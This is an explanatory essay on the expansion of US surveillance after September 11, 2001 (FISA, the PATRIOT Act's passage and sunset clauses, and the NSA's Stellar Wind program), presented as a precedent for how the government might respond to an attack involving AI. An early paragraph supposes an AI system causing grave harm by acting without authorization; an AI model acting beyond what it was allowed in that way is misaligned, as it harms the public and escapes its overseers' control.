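# The expansion of US surveillance after September 11, 2001 as a precedent for responding to an AI attack

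## US surveillance law before September 2001

On September 11, 2001, nineteen members of al Qaeda hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. Within weeks, Congress expanded the government's surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act. The executive branch began secretly collecting communications records, and over the next few years the government created new security agencies. Congress made some of these measures temporary. Several have ended, others still operate a quarter of a century later, and a few continued under a different legal basis.

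The US government might treat grave harm caused by an AI system as an attack on the nation, whether somebody used the system as a weapon or it acted without authorization. If the United States then responded as it did to September 11, which emergency measures would last, and for how long? Understanding the answer requires knowing the rules in place on September 10, 2001, because much of what came next loosened or bypassed them. Those rules were themselves a reaction to an earlier expansion of surveillance.

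### The Church Committee

Before 1978 the executive branch ran national security surveillance largely on its own authority. In 1975, after press reports of domestic spying, the Senate set up a select committee under Senator Frank Church to investigate the intelligence agencies. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) reported that FBI headquarters alone had compiled more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files, many covering several people. The CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had obtained millions of private telegrams from three telegraph companies between 1947 and 1975. The FBI had at one point listed at least 26,000 people to round up in a "national emergency".

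The agencies also acted on what they collected. Under a program called COINTELPRO, the FBI sent anonymous letters to break up marriages and get people fired. From late 1963 until Martin Luther King's death in 1968, it worked to destroy him as a civil rights leader, and it mailed him a tape made with microphones hidden in his hotel rooms. Most of this activity began with a narrower aim, such as catching spies or preventing violence, and then expanded. One witness, who had coordinated a 1970 effort to win approval for more illegal domestic activity, described a move from the "kid with a bomb to the kid with a picket sign". The FBI investigated the NAACP for over 25 years to see whether it had Communist ties, although a report in the first year had found that the organization tended to avoid such ties.

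Between 1960 and 1974 the FBI ran more than 500,000 investigations of supposed subversives, yet the government had prosecuted nobody since 1957 under the main laws meant to justify them. The Church Committee credited FBI informants inside terrorist groups with information that had prevented serious violence, and directed its criticism at the sweeping programs.

Two of its findings are especially relevant to how long emergency measures last, and one of them concerns secrecy. The United States had taken harsh emergency measures before, including the Sedition Act of 1798 and the detention of 120,000 Japanese Americans in the Second World War, but mostly in the open, and the victims could go to court. People outside the agencies could not challenge secret programs because they did not know about them.

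Surveillance could also continue after the authority for it had ended. At a Church Committee hearing in November 1975, senators heard how the NSA's telegram program had grown out of wartime censorship. Military censors stationed at the telegraph companies had screened all international traffic and passed on the messages of foreign intelligence targets, and the copying continued for three decades after the war. Mail opening is an even clearer example. In 1970 the heads of the FBI and CIA signed a document for President Nixon in which they admitted the practice was illegal, falsely described it as discontinued, and proposed resuming it. Nixon approved the proposal but withdrew his approval five days later, and the CIA kept opening letters.

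### The bargain of 1978

The Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups for security reasons, but left open what it needed to wiretap foreign powers and their agents. Congress addressed that question in the *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978*, or FISA. The law gave agencies a lawful way to wiretap secretly for intelligence inside the United States, but required them to persuade a judge each time. This was a middle course between banning warrantless national security wiretaps and leaving them to the president.

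The judges sit on a special court, the FISA court. The Chief Justice originally picked seven sitting federal district judges for it, each from a different region and for a single term of at most seven years. The U.S. Code's *Designation of judges* now sets the number at eleven. Proceedings are secret and *ex parte*, meaning the judge hears only the government. If a judge refuses an application, the government cannot take it to another judge on the court, but it can appeal to a three-judge court of review and from there to the Supreme Court. The target normally never learns of the proceedings.

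An application for a surveillance order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) had to name or describe the target and have the Attorney General's approval. The national security adviser or another senior official also had to certify that the information sought was foreign intelligence, that obtaining it was "the purpose" of the surveillance, and that normal investigative methods could not reasonably obtain it. To approve the application, the judge had to find probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent, and that such a power or agent was using or about to use the telephone line or place to be monitored. "Foreign power" covered groups engaged in international terrorism as well as governments, so al Qaeda fell within the definition long before 2001.

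The FISA standard differs from the one for an ordinary criminal warrant, which requires probable cause that a search will turn up evidence of a crime. A foreign diplomat qualifies as a FISA target simply by holding that job. Congress set a stricter test for American citizens and permanent residents, who qualify only if they knowingly take part in activities such as terrorism, sabotage or clandestine intelligence work that breaks or may break criminal law. A judge may not count them as foreign agents solely for speech or association that the First Amendment protects. The government must also follow "minimization procedures", which limit how much information about Americans it keeps and shares.

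A FISA order against an individual lasted up to 90 days, and extending it required new findings. In an emergency, the Attorney General could start a wiretap without an order if an application reached a judge within 24 hours. If the judge refused it, the government could not use the results as evidence. After Congress declared war, the president could authorize surveillance without court orders for fifteen days, but Congress has not declared war since 1942, so this provision has never been used. FISA and the law on criminal wiretaps were to be the "exclusive means" of electronic surveillance in the country, and an official who intentionally conducted surveillance outside the law faced up to five years in prison.

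*A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005), by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, describes how an application for a surveillance order was prepared before September 2001. An FBI field office wrote up its evidence, supervisors and lawyers at headquarters edited it, and a Justice Department office then drafted the court papers and presented them at a hearing. The process normally took several months, though officials could finish in hours when they feared an imminent attack. The court of review heard its first appeal only in 2002, 24 years after Congress created it. Since only the government could appeal, and only against a refusal, the lack of earlier appeals suggests that the court rarely refused an application in a way the government wanted to contest. It may also reflect the months of internal vetting, which removed weak cases before a judge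 saw them.

The 1978 Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) had limits that became important later. It covered surveillance of particular targets, mostly inside the United States, and did not regulate most of the NSA's collection abroad. It regulated access to communications through individual orders and made no provision for collecting a whole population's records and then searching them for suspects.

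### Content and metadata

A telephone call produces content, which is what the people say, and metadata, which is the record of which number called which, when, and for how long. American constitutional law treats the two very differently because of a Supreme Court case that arose from a robbery in Baltimore.

In March 1976 a robber began making threatening calls to his victim, Patricia McDonough. Police suspected Michael Lee Smith and, without a warrant, asked the telephone company to monitor his line with a pen register, which recorded the numbers he dialed but no sound. It showed a call to McDonough, and a court convicted him. Smith argued that the police had searched him in violation of the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches.

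In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to three that people have no constitutional privacy claim in the phone numbers they dial. Under an earlier case, the government conducts a "search" only when it invades an expectation of privacy that a person really holds and that society accepts as reasonable. Justice Blackmun, writing for the majority, found that Smith's claim met neither condition. He reasoned that callers know they must give the number to the phone company to get connected, and that they see their long-distance calls listed on the monthly bill. By voluntarily giving the company the numbers he dialed, Smith had taken the risk that it would pass them to the police. Lawyers call this reasoning the third-party doctrine.

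The dissenters disputed both parts of the argument. Justice Stewart doubted that anyone would be happy to have a list of their calls broadcast, since it could "reveal the most intimate details of a person's life". Justice Marshall objected that nobody "assumes a risk" without a choice, and that giving up the telephone was not a realistic option. He also worried about journalists' sources and members of unpopular political groups, a concern supported by the Church Committee's report three years earlier.

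Smith v. Maryland concerned one phone line and one suspect, whom the police already had other reasons to investigate. But if a caller has no protected interest in a dialed number, it is hard to see why a million callers would have one, and government lawyers later relied on that reasoning. Privacy in metadata therefore depended on Congress. FISA's original definition of "contents" was broad enough to include the identity of the parties and the existence of a call, and in 1986, according to The IT Law Wiki, Congress began requiring a court order for pen registers. Congress could also remove these protections, and might do so quickly after an attack.

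### The wall

The word "purpose" in FISA, passed in 1978, unexpectedly came to restrict how prosecutors could use intelligence wiretaps. The FBI investigates terrorism and espionage both as crimes and as intelligence matters. *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing* (Grewe 2004), written for the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks, explains that the FBI had different legal tools for each kind of investigation. FISA orders were an intelligence tool, and judges feared that prosecutors would use them to avoid the stricter rules for criminal warrants. So from 1980 the courts let prosecutors use intelligence wiretaps as evidence only if foreign intelligence had been the "primary purpose" of the surveillance.

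For years the Justice Department managed the relationship between intelligence and criminal investigations informally. In 1994 the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, and the official in charge of FISA applications worried that prosecutors had been too close to the case. He proposed in a memorandum a "Chinese Wall" between the two kinds of investigation. The Attorney General issued milder procedures in July 1995. They allowed FBI agents to consult prosecutors, and sometimes required them to, but barred prosecutors from directing an intelligence investigation.

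FBI agents were much more cautious than the procedures required. According to the Office of the Inspector General, they came to believe that any conversation with a prosecutor could lose them a wiretap, and a deputy director told them that breaking the contact rules was a "career stopper". The FBI then separated its own intelligence agents from its criminal agents. In 2000 the Justice Department admitted errors in about 100 FISA applications, and many of the errors concerned how well the wall was working. In response, the FISA court required anyone who read FISA material to sign a certification that the court's approval was needed before passing it to criminal investigators.

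In August 2001, the FBI's New York office learned that Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, two of the future hijackers, were in the country. Because of the wall between intelligence and criminal investigations, the office kept its criminal investigators out of the search for them. Nobody can know whether a larger search would have found the two men in time, but supporters of new surveillance powers could cite the episode as a concrete failure. The PATRIOT Act then changed FISA's requirement that foreign intelligence be "the purpose" of surveillance to "a significant purpose". In 2002, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review held that neither FISA nor the Constitution had ever required the wall.

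By the time of that ruling, officials had spent two decades extending a limit on their own powers well beyond anything in the statute, out of habit and fear for their careers. Officials' practice can become stricter than the law as well as looser, although accounts of emergency powers usually describe powers growing and limits shrinking.

### What it means for a measure to last

A sunset clause is meant to keep an emergency power temporary by ending it on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) without one, but asked its intelligence committees to report once a year for five years on whether to amend, repeal or keep the law.

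The National Emergencies Act of 1976 allows the president to declare a national emergency, which the act does not define, and then use special powers found in other statutes. The Brennan Center for Justice, in *A Guide to Emergency Powers and Their Use* (2018), counted 123 of these powers, on subjects from trade to military staffing, and 13 more that require a declaration by Congress. The president's declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it.

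A power with a sunset clause expires if Congress does nothing, whereas the president alone can continue a national emergency, and Congress needs enough votes to override a veto if it wants to end one. By September 2019, according to the Brennan Center's updated figures, 34 of the 62 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act were still in effect, and those that had ended had lasted 9.6 years on average. In 2017, President Trump used the September 11 emergency to address a shortage of Air Force pilots.

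Much of the disagreement about the legacy of 2001 comes from confusing three meanings of "lasting". A statute lasts if it remains in force. A practice lasts if officials continue it under the original authority or another one; the NSA's copying of telegrams after wartime censorship ended is an example. An institution lasts if it survives with its staff and budget, even if its powers change, as the FISA court's have.

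Surveillance can continue after the law authorizing it expires. Section 702 of FISA, the 2008 provision for collecting foreigners' communications from US companies without individual warrants, expired on June 12, 2026. A transition rule keeps existing court authorizations in effect until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The FISA court had reportedly issued a one-year authorization that March. Collection was still under way on December 4, 2026, although the statute had not been renewed, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

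## The attacks and the USA PATRIOT Act, September to October 2001

President Bush signed the PATRIOT Act on October 26, 2001, 45 days after the attacks. By then the government had declared a national emergency and gone to war, and Congress would never have to renew the authority for either.

### The emergency and the authorization of force

On September 14 Bush proclaimed a national emergency dating from September 11. The proclamation cited "the continuing and immediate threat of further attacks" and activated a few standby military powers, chiefly the power to call reservists to active duty. It granted no surveillance powers. Presidents renewed it year after year.

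On the same day, both houses passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force, the Senate by 98 to 0 and the House by 420 to 1. The White House had sent the Senate its own draft on September 12, before anyone knew for certain who was behind the attacks. Vermeule (2008), in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, compares that draft with the enacted text. The draft would have allowed force against those behind the attacks and also "to deter and pre-empt any future acts of terrorism or aggression". Congressional leaders removed the second, open-ended part. They worried less about civil liberties than about Congress's own power, since a president with that clause might never again have to ask Congress before fighting terrorists. They also refused to give the president standing authority to spend whatever he thought necessary. Minutes before the Senate voted, the White House asked to add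 the words "in the United States", which would have expressly authorized military force at home, but Senate leaders refused.

The law lets the president use "all necessary and appropriate force," but only against the nations, organizations or persons that he determines planned, authorized, committed or aided the attacks, or harbored those who did. Congress set no end date. It voted down a requirement for periodic reports and relied instead on a cross-reference to the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on reporting military action to Congress.

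### From the Justice Department's draft to the final votes

The surveillance legislation took longer. On September 13 the Senate attached some wiretap provisions to a spending bill after a short debate. Patrick Leahy, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, objected that he had had no time to study them. Attorney General John Ashcroft outlined a much larger package on September 19. *The USA PATRIOT Act* (Doyle, 2002) traces the final law to this Justice Department draft, which Congress substantially modified.

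Much of the draft predated the attacks. A New York Law School professor, in History News Network's *The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (2005), recalled that many observers saw a compendium of proposals that had repeatedly failed. The provisions that matter most here have a more mixed history. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the Clinton administration asked for broader "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone. Congress left them out of its 1996 antiterrorism law, then granted them for criminal cases in 1998. In 2000, Congress considered a clause allowing delayed notice of searches as part of a methamphetamine bill, but dropped it before passage. So the Justice Department was partly reviving requests that Congress had refused and partly asking to extend to intelligence cases powers it already had in criminal ones.

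Opponents in 2001 argued that recycled proposals could hardly be an answer to a new threat. Vermeule's more innocent explanation is that drafting new law takes time, so officials in a hurry use proposals they already have. Both can be true, and in either case the powers a government failed to get before an attack are a good guide to what it will ask for afterward.

The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee refused to take up Ashcroft's draft as written. Among other things, the draft would have let the attorney general detain any foreigner indefinitely on national security grounds without judicial review. The committee's chairman, James Sensenbrenner, and its senior Democrat, John Conyers, announced a compromise on October 1, and the committee approved it 36 to 0. Conyers could not remember the committee ever casting such a unanimous vote. The compromise bill, printed in the House Judiciary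 Committee's *Provide Appropriate Tools Required to Intercept and Obstruct Terrorism (PATRIOT) Act* (2001), set nearly all of the new surveillance powers to expire on December 31, 2003.

The House never voted on that bill. On the night of October 11 the Senate passed its own version 96 to 1. By the next morning House Republican leaders and administration officials had negotiated a substitute based on the Senate text, and the leadership brought it to the floor with one hour of debate and no amendments. In the debate, recorded in the Congressional Record (2001), David Obey of Wisconsin complained, "We are going to be asked to vote blind". Members disagreed about the substitute's length, which they put at 140, 175 and 187 pages, and about whether its powers would expire. Carolyn Maloney said that the sunset provision was gone, Mark Kirk said that nothing in the bill would last more than five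 years, and Sensenbrenner said that the sunset was three years with a possible two-year extension.

Sensenbrenner said in defense that the Senate text had been public for over a week and that the changes since then came from ideas both parties' staffs had exchanged. This was a reasonable defense of the bill's main outline but a weaker one of its details, which determined which powers would expire. The House passed the substitute by 337 to 79.

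Sensenbrenner's staff wrote a candid account that day, the House Judiciary Committee's *Description of the latest version of the PATRIOT Act* (2001). They had been instructed to start from the Senate bill, negotiate a few major issues and then "jettison" House provisions that the Senate lacked. The committee had wanted courts to exclude illegally obtained electronic messages from evidence and agencies to report how often they read such messages, but the substitute bill dropped both provisions. The committee had also required a judge's approval before prosecutors shared secret grand jury material with intelligence agencies, whereas the substitute let prosecutors share it first and notify the court afterwards. Still, the staff judged most core provisions "very similar or identical" to the committee's.

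House and Senate leaders settled the remaining differences in private, without a formal conference committee, while much of Capitol Hill was closed because of letters containing anthrax. Dick Armey, the Republican House majority leader, wanted separate votes on the measures, but congressional leaders overruled him, according to the Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook on Policy*. A single vote suited the administration because members then had to either support or oppose the president's antiterrorism effort. The House passed the final bill 357 to 66 on October 24, and the Senate passed it 98 to 1 on October 25, with Russ Feingold of Wisconsin again casting the only vote against.

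### What the Act changed

The PATRIOT Act is 342 pages long and covers money laundering, immigration and criminal penalties as well as surveillance. Most of the later debate was about five of its sections.

**Roving wiretaps (section 206).** FISA had required a separate order for each phone the government tapped, so a target could evade surveillance by repeatedly changing phones. Section 206 let the FISA court issue one order that followed the target to any phone or provider, if the judge found that the target's actions might prevent the government from identifying the company whose help it needed. Criminal investigators already had a similar power, but the FISA version was looser in that an application could describe a target without naming him. Critics pointed out that an order might therefore specify neither the person nor the phone.

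**Delayed-notice searches (section 213).** Officers who search a home under a warrant normally leave a copy of the warrant and a receipt for what they take. Some federal appeals courts had allowed officers to enter secretly and tell the occupant later, but no general statute did, and the courts differed on the conditions. Section 213 set a national rule that let a judge allow delay after finding reasonable cause to believe that immediate notice might have an "adverse result", such as flight, destroyed evidence or a seriously jeopardized investigation. Notice then had to follow within a "reasonable period", which the judge could extend. The section applied to searches for evidence of any federal crime, not just terrorism.

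**Business records (section 215).** Since 1998 the FBI had been able to ask the FISA court for the records of four kinds of business: transport carriers, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms. It had to offer specific facts giving reason to believe that the person in the records was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 removed both limits. The FBI could now seek "any tangible things" from anyone, and only had to state that they were for an authorized investigation into terrorism or spying, or to obtain foreign intelligence that did not concern an American. If the application met those terms, the judge had to grant it. An investigation of an American could not rest solely on activity that the First Amendment protects. The recipient could not tell others about the order. From 2006 the government used this section to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, although the change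 from records about a suspect to records for an investigation had looked technical in 2001.

**The purpose test (section 218).** This section addressed the wall between prosecutors and intelligence agents. FISA had required that gathering foreign intelligence be "the purpose" of a wiretap. The administration asked Congress to change this to "a purpose", and Congress chose "a significant purpose". Prosecutors could now work closely with intelligence agents, and even help to direct them, without putting the wiretap at risk. Of the five changes, this one was most clearly connected to something that had gone wrong before the attacks.

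Section 505 of the Act loosened the rules for national security letters, the written demands by which the FBI obtains phone, bank and credit records without going to a judge. Previously, a senior official, usually at headquarters, had to certify that specific facts linked the person in the records to a foreign power. Under the Act, the head of a field office could sign a letter, and the records needed only to be relevant to an authorized investigation of international terrorism or spying. The House Judiciary Committee's staff defended the change by pointing out that any federal prosecutor could get the same phone records in a criminal investigation by issuing a subpoena. But if a criminal investigation leads to a prosecution, a defendant and a judge see the evidence, whereas an intelligence inquiry may never come before anyone outside the government. After Smith v. Maryland, statutory limits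 were also the main protection for these phone records.

Except for the section on secret searches, each of these five sections shifted the law's focus from a person to an investigation, or from one device to all of a person's communications. None of the five explicitly authorized mass collection.

### Which powers would expire

The demand for a sunset clause came from Congress, largely from conservatives. In American RadioWorks' *Patrick Leahy*, Leahy credited Armey with helping him put end dates on parts of the bill, so that Congress would have to review whether those parts had improved security. The administration opposed any end date. On October 17 a White House envoy told the leaders to remove the sunset, and by Leahy's account, reported by WNYC Studios, the Republican speaker of the House, Dennis Hastert, told the envoy to shut up or get out. Vermeule relates that during the final bargaining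 Tom Daschle, who led the Senate's Democrats, asked the White House negotiator, Timothy Flanigan, whether his objection meant that the president would veto the bill, and Flanigan had to say no.

So the act kept the sunset, set for December 31, 2005. The Department of Justice later listed sixteen provisions that would expire, including sections 206, 215 and 218, a section letting investigators share wiretap contents with intelligence officials, and another relaxing the rules for intelligence pen registers. The Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* lists several surveillance sections that were permanent from the start, including section 213 and section 216, which extended criminal pen registers to the internet.

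The sunset clause did not cover national security letters, because it applied only to Title II of the Act and the section on the letters was in Title V. In the committee's unanimous bill, the equivalent section had been in the title that was set to expire. Replacing that bill overnight therefore affected how long the powers lasted more than what they allowed.

| Power | Committee's bill | Act as signed |
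|---|---|---|
| Roving FISA wiretaps | Ends December 31, 2003 | Ends December 31, 2005 |
| Delayed-notice searches | Not included | Permanent |
| Business records | Ends December 31, 2003 | Ends December 31, 2005 |
| "Significant purpose" test | Ends December 31, 2003 | Ends December 31, 2005 |
| National security letters | Ends December 31, 2003 | Permanent |

The right-hand column follows no obvious principle. The power to order the release of business records was temporary even though it required a judge, while the power to demand phone records by letter was permanent and required none. The clause also allowed the expiring powers to continue for intelligence investigations that had begun before the deadline and for crimes committed before it. An investigation of al Qaeda opened in 2001 could therefore have kept using them indefinitely.

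The Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Congress* argued that four years was too long and two would have been enough, since Congress could reenact the law if the emergency persisted. The administration, by contrast, worried that terrorists would outlast the deadline. Neither side could know in October 2001 how long the threat would continue. That uncertainty is a good argument for setting a date that forces Congress to reconsider the law, though not for any particular date.

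### What the public would accept

Congress voted when public opinion was most favorable to new powers. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the average person will have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. In 1997, 29 percent said yes and 62 percent said no. In the week after the attacks, 55 percent said yes and 35 percent said no. By the summer of 2002, 49 percent said yes and 45 percent said no, and by 2011 a majority again said no, 54 percent to 40.

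Pew asked people what they thought would be necessary, which is different from what they wanted. A person could answer yes with regret, or no because the existing powers seemed good enough. The political scientists Darren Davis and Brian Silver put the choice more directly in *Civil Liberties vs. Security* (2004). Their interviewers telephoned a national random sample of 1,448 adults between mid-November 2001 and mid-January 2002, with extra interviews of Black and Hispanic Americans. They asked respondents to choose between giving up some civil liberties to curb terrorism and preserving freedoms above all, even at some risk. Forty-five percent chose to give up some liberties and 55 percent chose to preserve them, so there was no public majority for the trade in general, even though Congress had just passed the Act by huge margins.

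Davis and Silver then looked at who would trade civil liberties for security. The more threatened people felt, the less they supported civil liberties, but this depended on trust. People who distrusted the federal government were less willing to make the trade however threatened they felt. Black respondents were much less willing than white or Hispanic ones, even after the researchers allowed for other differences. Liberals were less willing than conservatives, but the gap narrowed among those who felt most threatened. A single survey cannot show that fear caused these attitudes, since people who already favored strong security measures may also have been more likely to say they felt threatened. If the pattern is causal, support for emergency powers should fall as fear fades and as trust declines, and Pew's later figures are consistent with that.

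### Did Congress restrain the president?

Vermeule, a law professor who favors broad deference to the executive in emergencies, disputes the usual criticism that panic produced the PATRIOT Act. He compares three laws: the authorization of force, the PATRIOT Act, and Britain's Terrorism Act 2006, which followed the suicide bombings that killed 52 people in London on July 7, 2005. He accepts that executives gain power after attacks, but argues that emergency conditions do not systematically push legislatures to grant more power than a rational legislature would.

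His most dramatic case is Britain, where police could hold terrorism suspects for 14 days without charge. Tony Blair's government asked for 90 days and refused every compromise. On November 9, 2005, 49 members of Blair's Labour Party helped defeat the proposal, and Parliament then accepted 28 days. David Winnick, the Labour member who proposed 28 days, said that doubling the existing limit did not seem unreasonable.

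Vermeule argues that the forces critics blame also work against the executive. Urgency can do so because, in standard bargaining theory, the side that loses more from delay concedes more. A president who must show leadership, and who will take most of the blame for another attack, may be in a greater hurry than senators who share the blame among a hundred. Flanigan's answer about the veto fits this. People can also fear government abuse as well as terrorists; within days of September 11, more than 150 organizations and 300 law professors had signed a statement in defense of civil liberties. National unity weakens party discipline, which is usually a president's best tool for getting bills through a chamber his party controls. And legislators who cannot judge the evidence may pick something between the competing proposals.

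The evidence on the PATRIOT Act supports part of this. The administration wanted no sunset, but Congress added one. The administration also wanted to obtain business records with its own subpoenas, but Congress required it to apply to a court. Congress added a Justice Department official to review civil liberties complaints and a right to sue over leaked wiretap information. Vermeule also cites Beryl Howell, a former aide to Leahy, by whose count the Justice Department supplied only about a third of the Act's provisions. But Howell had some reason to stress the Senate's achievements, because she had worked for one of its negotiators, and her count gives a minor clause the same weight as section 215. All five of the powers described above had been on the administration's list.

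His account of the bill's path is also too generous. He writes that the House compromise became the "centerpiece" of the final law, but elsewhere he says that the law mostly followed the Senate version. The committee staff's description supports the second statement. Congressional leaders put the House compromise aside overnight, although it was the most deliberate work Congress did in those six weeks.

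Congress cut Ashcroft's draft back considerably, but it still loosened all five rules compared with the law on September 10. Vermeule acknowledges this choice of baselines, and says that what executives ask for is weak evidence of what they want. On the purpose test, Congress compromised between "the purpose" and "a purpose" by choosing "a significant purpose", which gave prosecutors nearly all they needed. Vermeule finds little sign that the administration gained by opening with extreme demands, but here the demand made a large change look like a moderate one.

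Under the detention power, the government had seven days to bring criminal charges against a certified suspect or begin deportation. Once it had done so, it could continue to hold the suspect, in some cases for renewable six-month periods, subject to review in court. Vermeule therefore overstates how sharply the seven-day limit cut what Ashcroft had sought. In practice the government did not need the new power, because the Justice Department held more than 700 foreigners on ordinary immigration charges after the attacks.

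Vermeule's comparison suggests that timing matters, although three laws are too few to prove it. Within three days, Congress limited the target of the war but not its length. Within six weeks, it secured expiration dates for parts of the PATRIOT Act. After four months, Parliament openly defeated the government. Vermeule describes real unity giving way to a pretense of unity and then to ordinary conflict. He also notes that in 2006, well outside the emergency, the Bush administration got almost everything it wanted in a law on military trials. That fits his view that emergencies can constrain presidents, but he acknowledges that the administration may have asked for less.

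Bush also expanded surveillance without waiting for Congress to pass legislation. On October 4, 2001, eight days before the House debated the substitute, he secretly authorized the NSA to collect communications without the court orders that FISA required. Most of the members debating sunset dates did not know about the authorization.

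## Secret bulk collection and its conversion into law, 2001 to 2008

The order that Bush signed on October 4, 2001 grew out of a question from Vice President Dick Cheney. In the weeks after the attacks, Cheney asked George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, whether the NSA could do more to prevent another one. Tenet passed the question to the NSA's director, General Michael Hayden, who answered that he could do nothing more within his existing authority. Tenet then asked what Hayden could do with more. The Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI (2009) reconstructed this exchange in a joint review, which the government released in redacted form in 2015 after The New York Times sued for it.

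The NSA watched for threats abroad and the FBI for threats at home, and Hayden's staff feared that neither was following calls and emails between suspected terrorists abroad and people in the United States. FISA required a court order to collect those messages from a wire inside the country. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009), in a draft report that the press published in 2013, put the average wait for an order at four to six weeks, and at a day or more even in an emergency. Nobody had foreseen in 1978 that FISA would also require the NSA to get a court order to read a foreigner's emails when it intercepted them at a webmail company in the United States, even if he never left his own country.

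Congress was already changing surveillance law, and the House intelligence committee asked the NSA to help draft an amendment that would let the president authorize surveillance without a court order. The NSA's general counsel wrote to the White House about it on September 20, 2001, but investigators later found no record of a reply. The NSA Office of the Inspector General could not establish why the effort ended, though it heard that officials feared a public debate would expose the agency's methods. The administration negotiated with Congress over roving wiretaps and the purpose test while secretly taking a much larger power.

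The NSA had already asked for part of that power. In 1999, worried about attacks at the turn of the millennium, the agency proposed tracing terrorists' contacts through American phone numbers, which it would hide from its own analysts. The Justice Department replied in December that FISA did not permit this. NSA staff revived the idea after September 11, much as Ashcroft's Justice Department revived wiretap proposals that Congress had refused.

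### What Stellar Wind collected

The NSA code-named the program Stellar Wind, and investigators later called it the President's Surveillance Program. It covered four kinds of data: the content of phone calls, the content of internet messages, phone metadata and internet metadata. The NSA could collect content if it had probable cause to believe that one party was engaged in international terrorism or, in the first months, was in Afghanistan. FISA also requires probable cause, but under this program NSA staff, rather than a judge, decided whether they had met that standard. The first order was worded loosely enough to cover calls between two people inside the United States. When David Addington, the Cheney aide who had drafted it, pointed this out, Hayden said the NSA would not collect such calls.

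The authorization let the NSA acquire metadata if one party was abroad or no party was known to be an American citizen. That wording seems to concern particular communications, but the NSA collected metadata in bulk. Its lawyers reasoned that the agency did not "acquire" a communication until an analyst selected it, so storing records in a database did not count as acquiring them. Two telephone companies sent the agency hourly or daily files on every call on their long-distance and international networks. Defenders of bulk collection have relied ever since on this distinction between gathering records and looking at them. The distinction has some merit, since the NSA estimated in August 2006 that its analysts would see about one in every four million of the phone records it held. But the government still held everyone else's records, and only the rules for searching them protected those people.

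Content collection was more selective. According to the NSA Office of the Inspector General, the agency targeted about 37,664 phone numbers and internet addresses between October 2001 and January 2007, and 8 percent of these were in the United States.

The collection depended on private companies. Three telephone companies, which together gave the NSA access to about 81 percent of international calls into and out of the country, agreed to help within days. The agency told companies that participation was voluntary and, over five years, sent them 147 letters describing the collection as lawful and authorized by the president. One internet company declined because it feared being sued. In 2003 one of the three telephone companies asked for an order to comply and written assurance from Attorney General John Ashcroft, who supplied both.

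Hayden told the staff he assembled on October 8, 2001 that the program was temporary, and at first they expected it to stop soon. Bush signed 43 authorizations between October 4, 2001 and December 8, 2006, an average of one every 45 days. For each renewal, the CIA and later a counterterrorism center wrote an assessment of the current terrorist threat. An aide ended the CIA's assessments with a paragraph, originally supplied by the White House, recommending that the surveillance continue. When a CIA lawyer thought a draft contained too little threat information to justify renewal, he asked the analysts for more. The Justice Department then considered whether the threat was still serious enough to make the searches reasonable.

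No director of central intelligence ever withheld his signature. The program expired every 45 days unless it was renewed, a far stricter limit than any in the PATRIOT Act, but this never ended it. Everyone who took part in a renewal worked for the president, and the threat assessments did not routinely address whether the surveillance had helped against earlier threats. The program was therefore bound to be renewed as long as al Qaeda remained dangerous.

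Around the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tenet determined that Iraq's intelligence service was engaged in terrorism, and Bush agreed that the NSA could also use the program against it. The agency did so until March 2004.

### Who knew, and the legal theory

By January 2007 the government had cleared 3,033 people to know about the program, including 1,936 at the NSA, 60 in Congress and 14 at the FISA court. But the White House kept out many of the people whose job was to oversee such a program. The NSA's inspector general learned of it only in August 2002. Larry Thompson, the deputy attorney general until 2003, never learned of it, although Ashcroft asked the White House to clear him.

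Hayden first briefed four leaders of the congressional intelligence committees on October 25, 2001, the day the Senate passed the PATRIOT Act. He and his successor gave 49 briefings to members and staff over the next five years, and Hayden recalled that nobody suggested stopping the program. This is hard to weigh, because the members could object but could not take an objection to the public or to most of their colleagues.

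Until 2006, the presiding judge was the only sitting member of the FISA court who knew about the warrantless surveillance program. Tips from the program could end up in applications for ordinary FISA warrants, so she and her predecessor made the Justice Department office that prepared the applications check them for such information. For a time, the presiding judge handled all the affected cases herself. James Baker, who ran the office, had discovered the program only when he noticed strange wording in an application. He had to ask his own lawyers to change their applications without telling them why.

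John Yoo alone provided the legal justification for the program. He was a deputy in the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that issues binding legal advice to the executive branch. He wrote the first opinion directly supporting the program, dated November 2, 2001, four weeks after the program began. His immediate superior was not allowed to know about the program.

Yoo admitted that the president's order was "in tension with FISA" and its exclusive-means rule, but he argued that the rule would be unconstitutional if it bound the president, because it would invade his powers as commander in chief. Since courts prefer to read statutes in a way that keeps them constitutional, Yoo treated FISA as a "safe harbor", a procedure that presidents may use or ignore. The remaining obstacle was the Fourth Amendment. Yoo argued that it did not protect foreigners abroad, that messages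 crossing the border resembled luggage that customs officers may search, and that the national interest in stopping attacks outweighed privacy.

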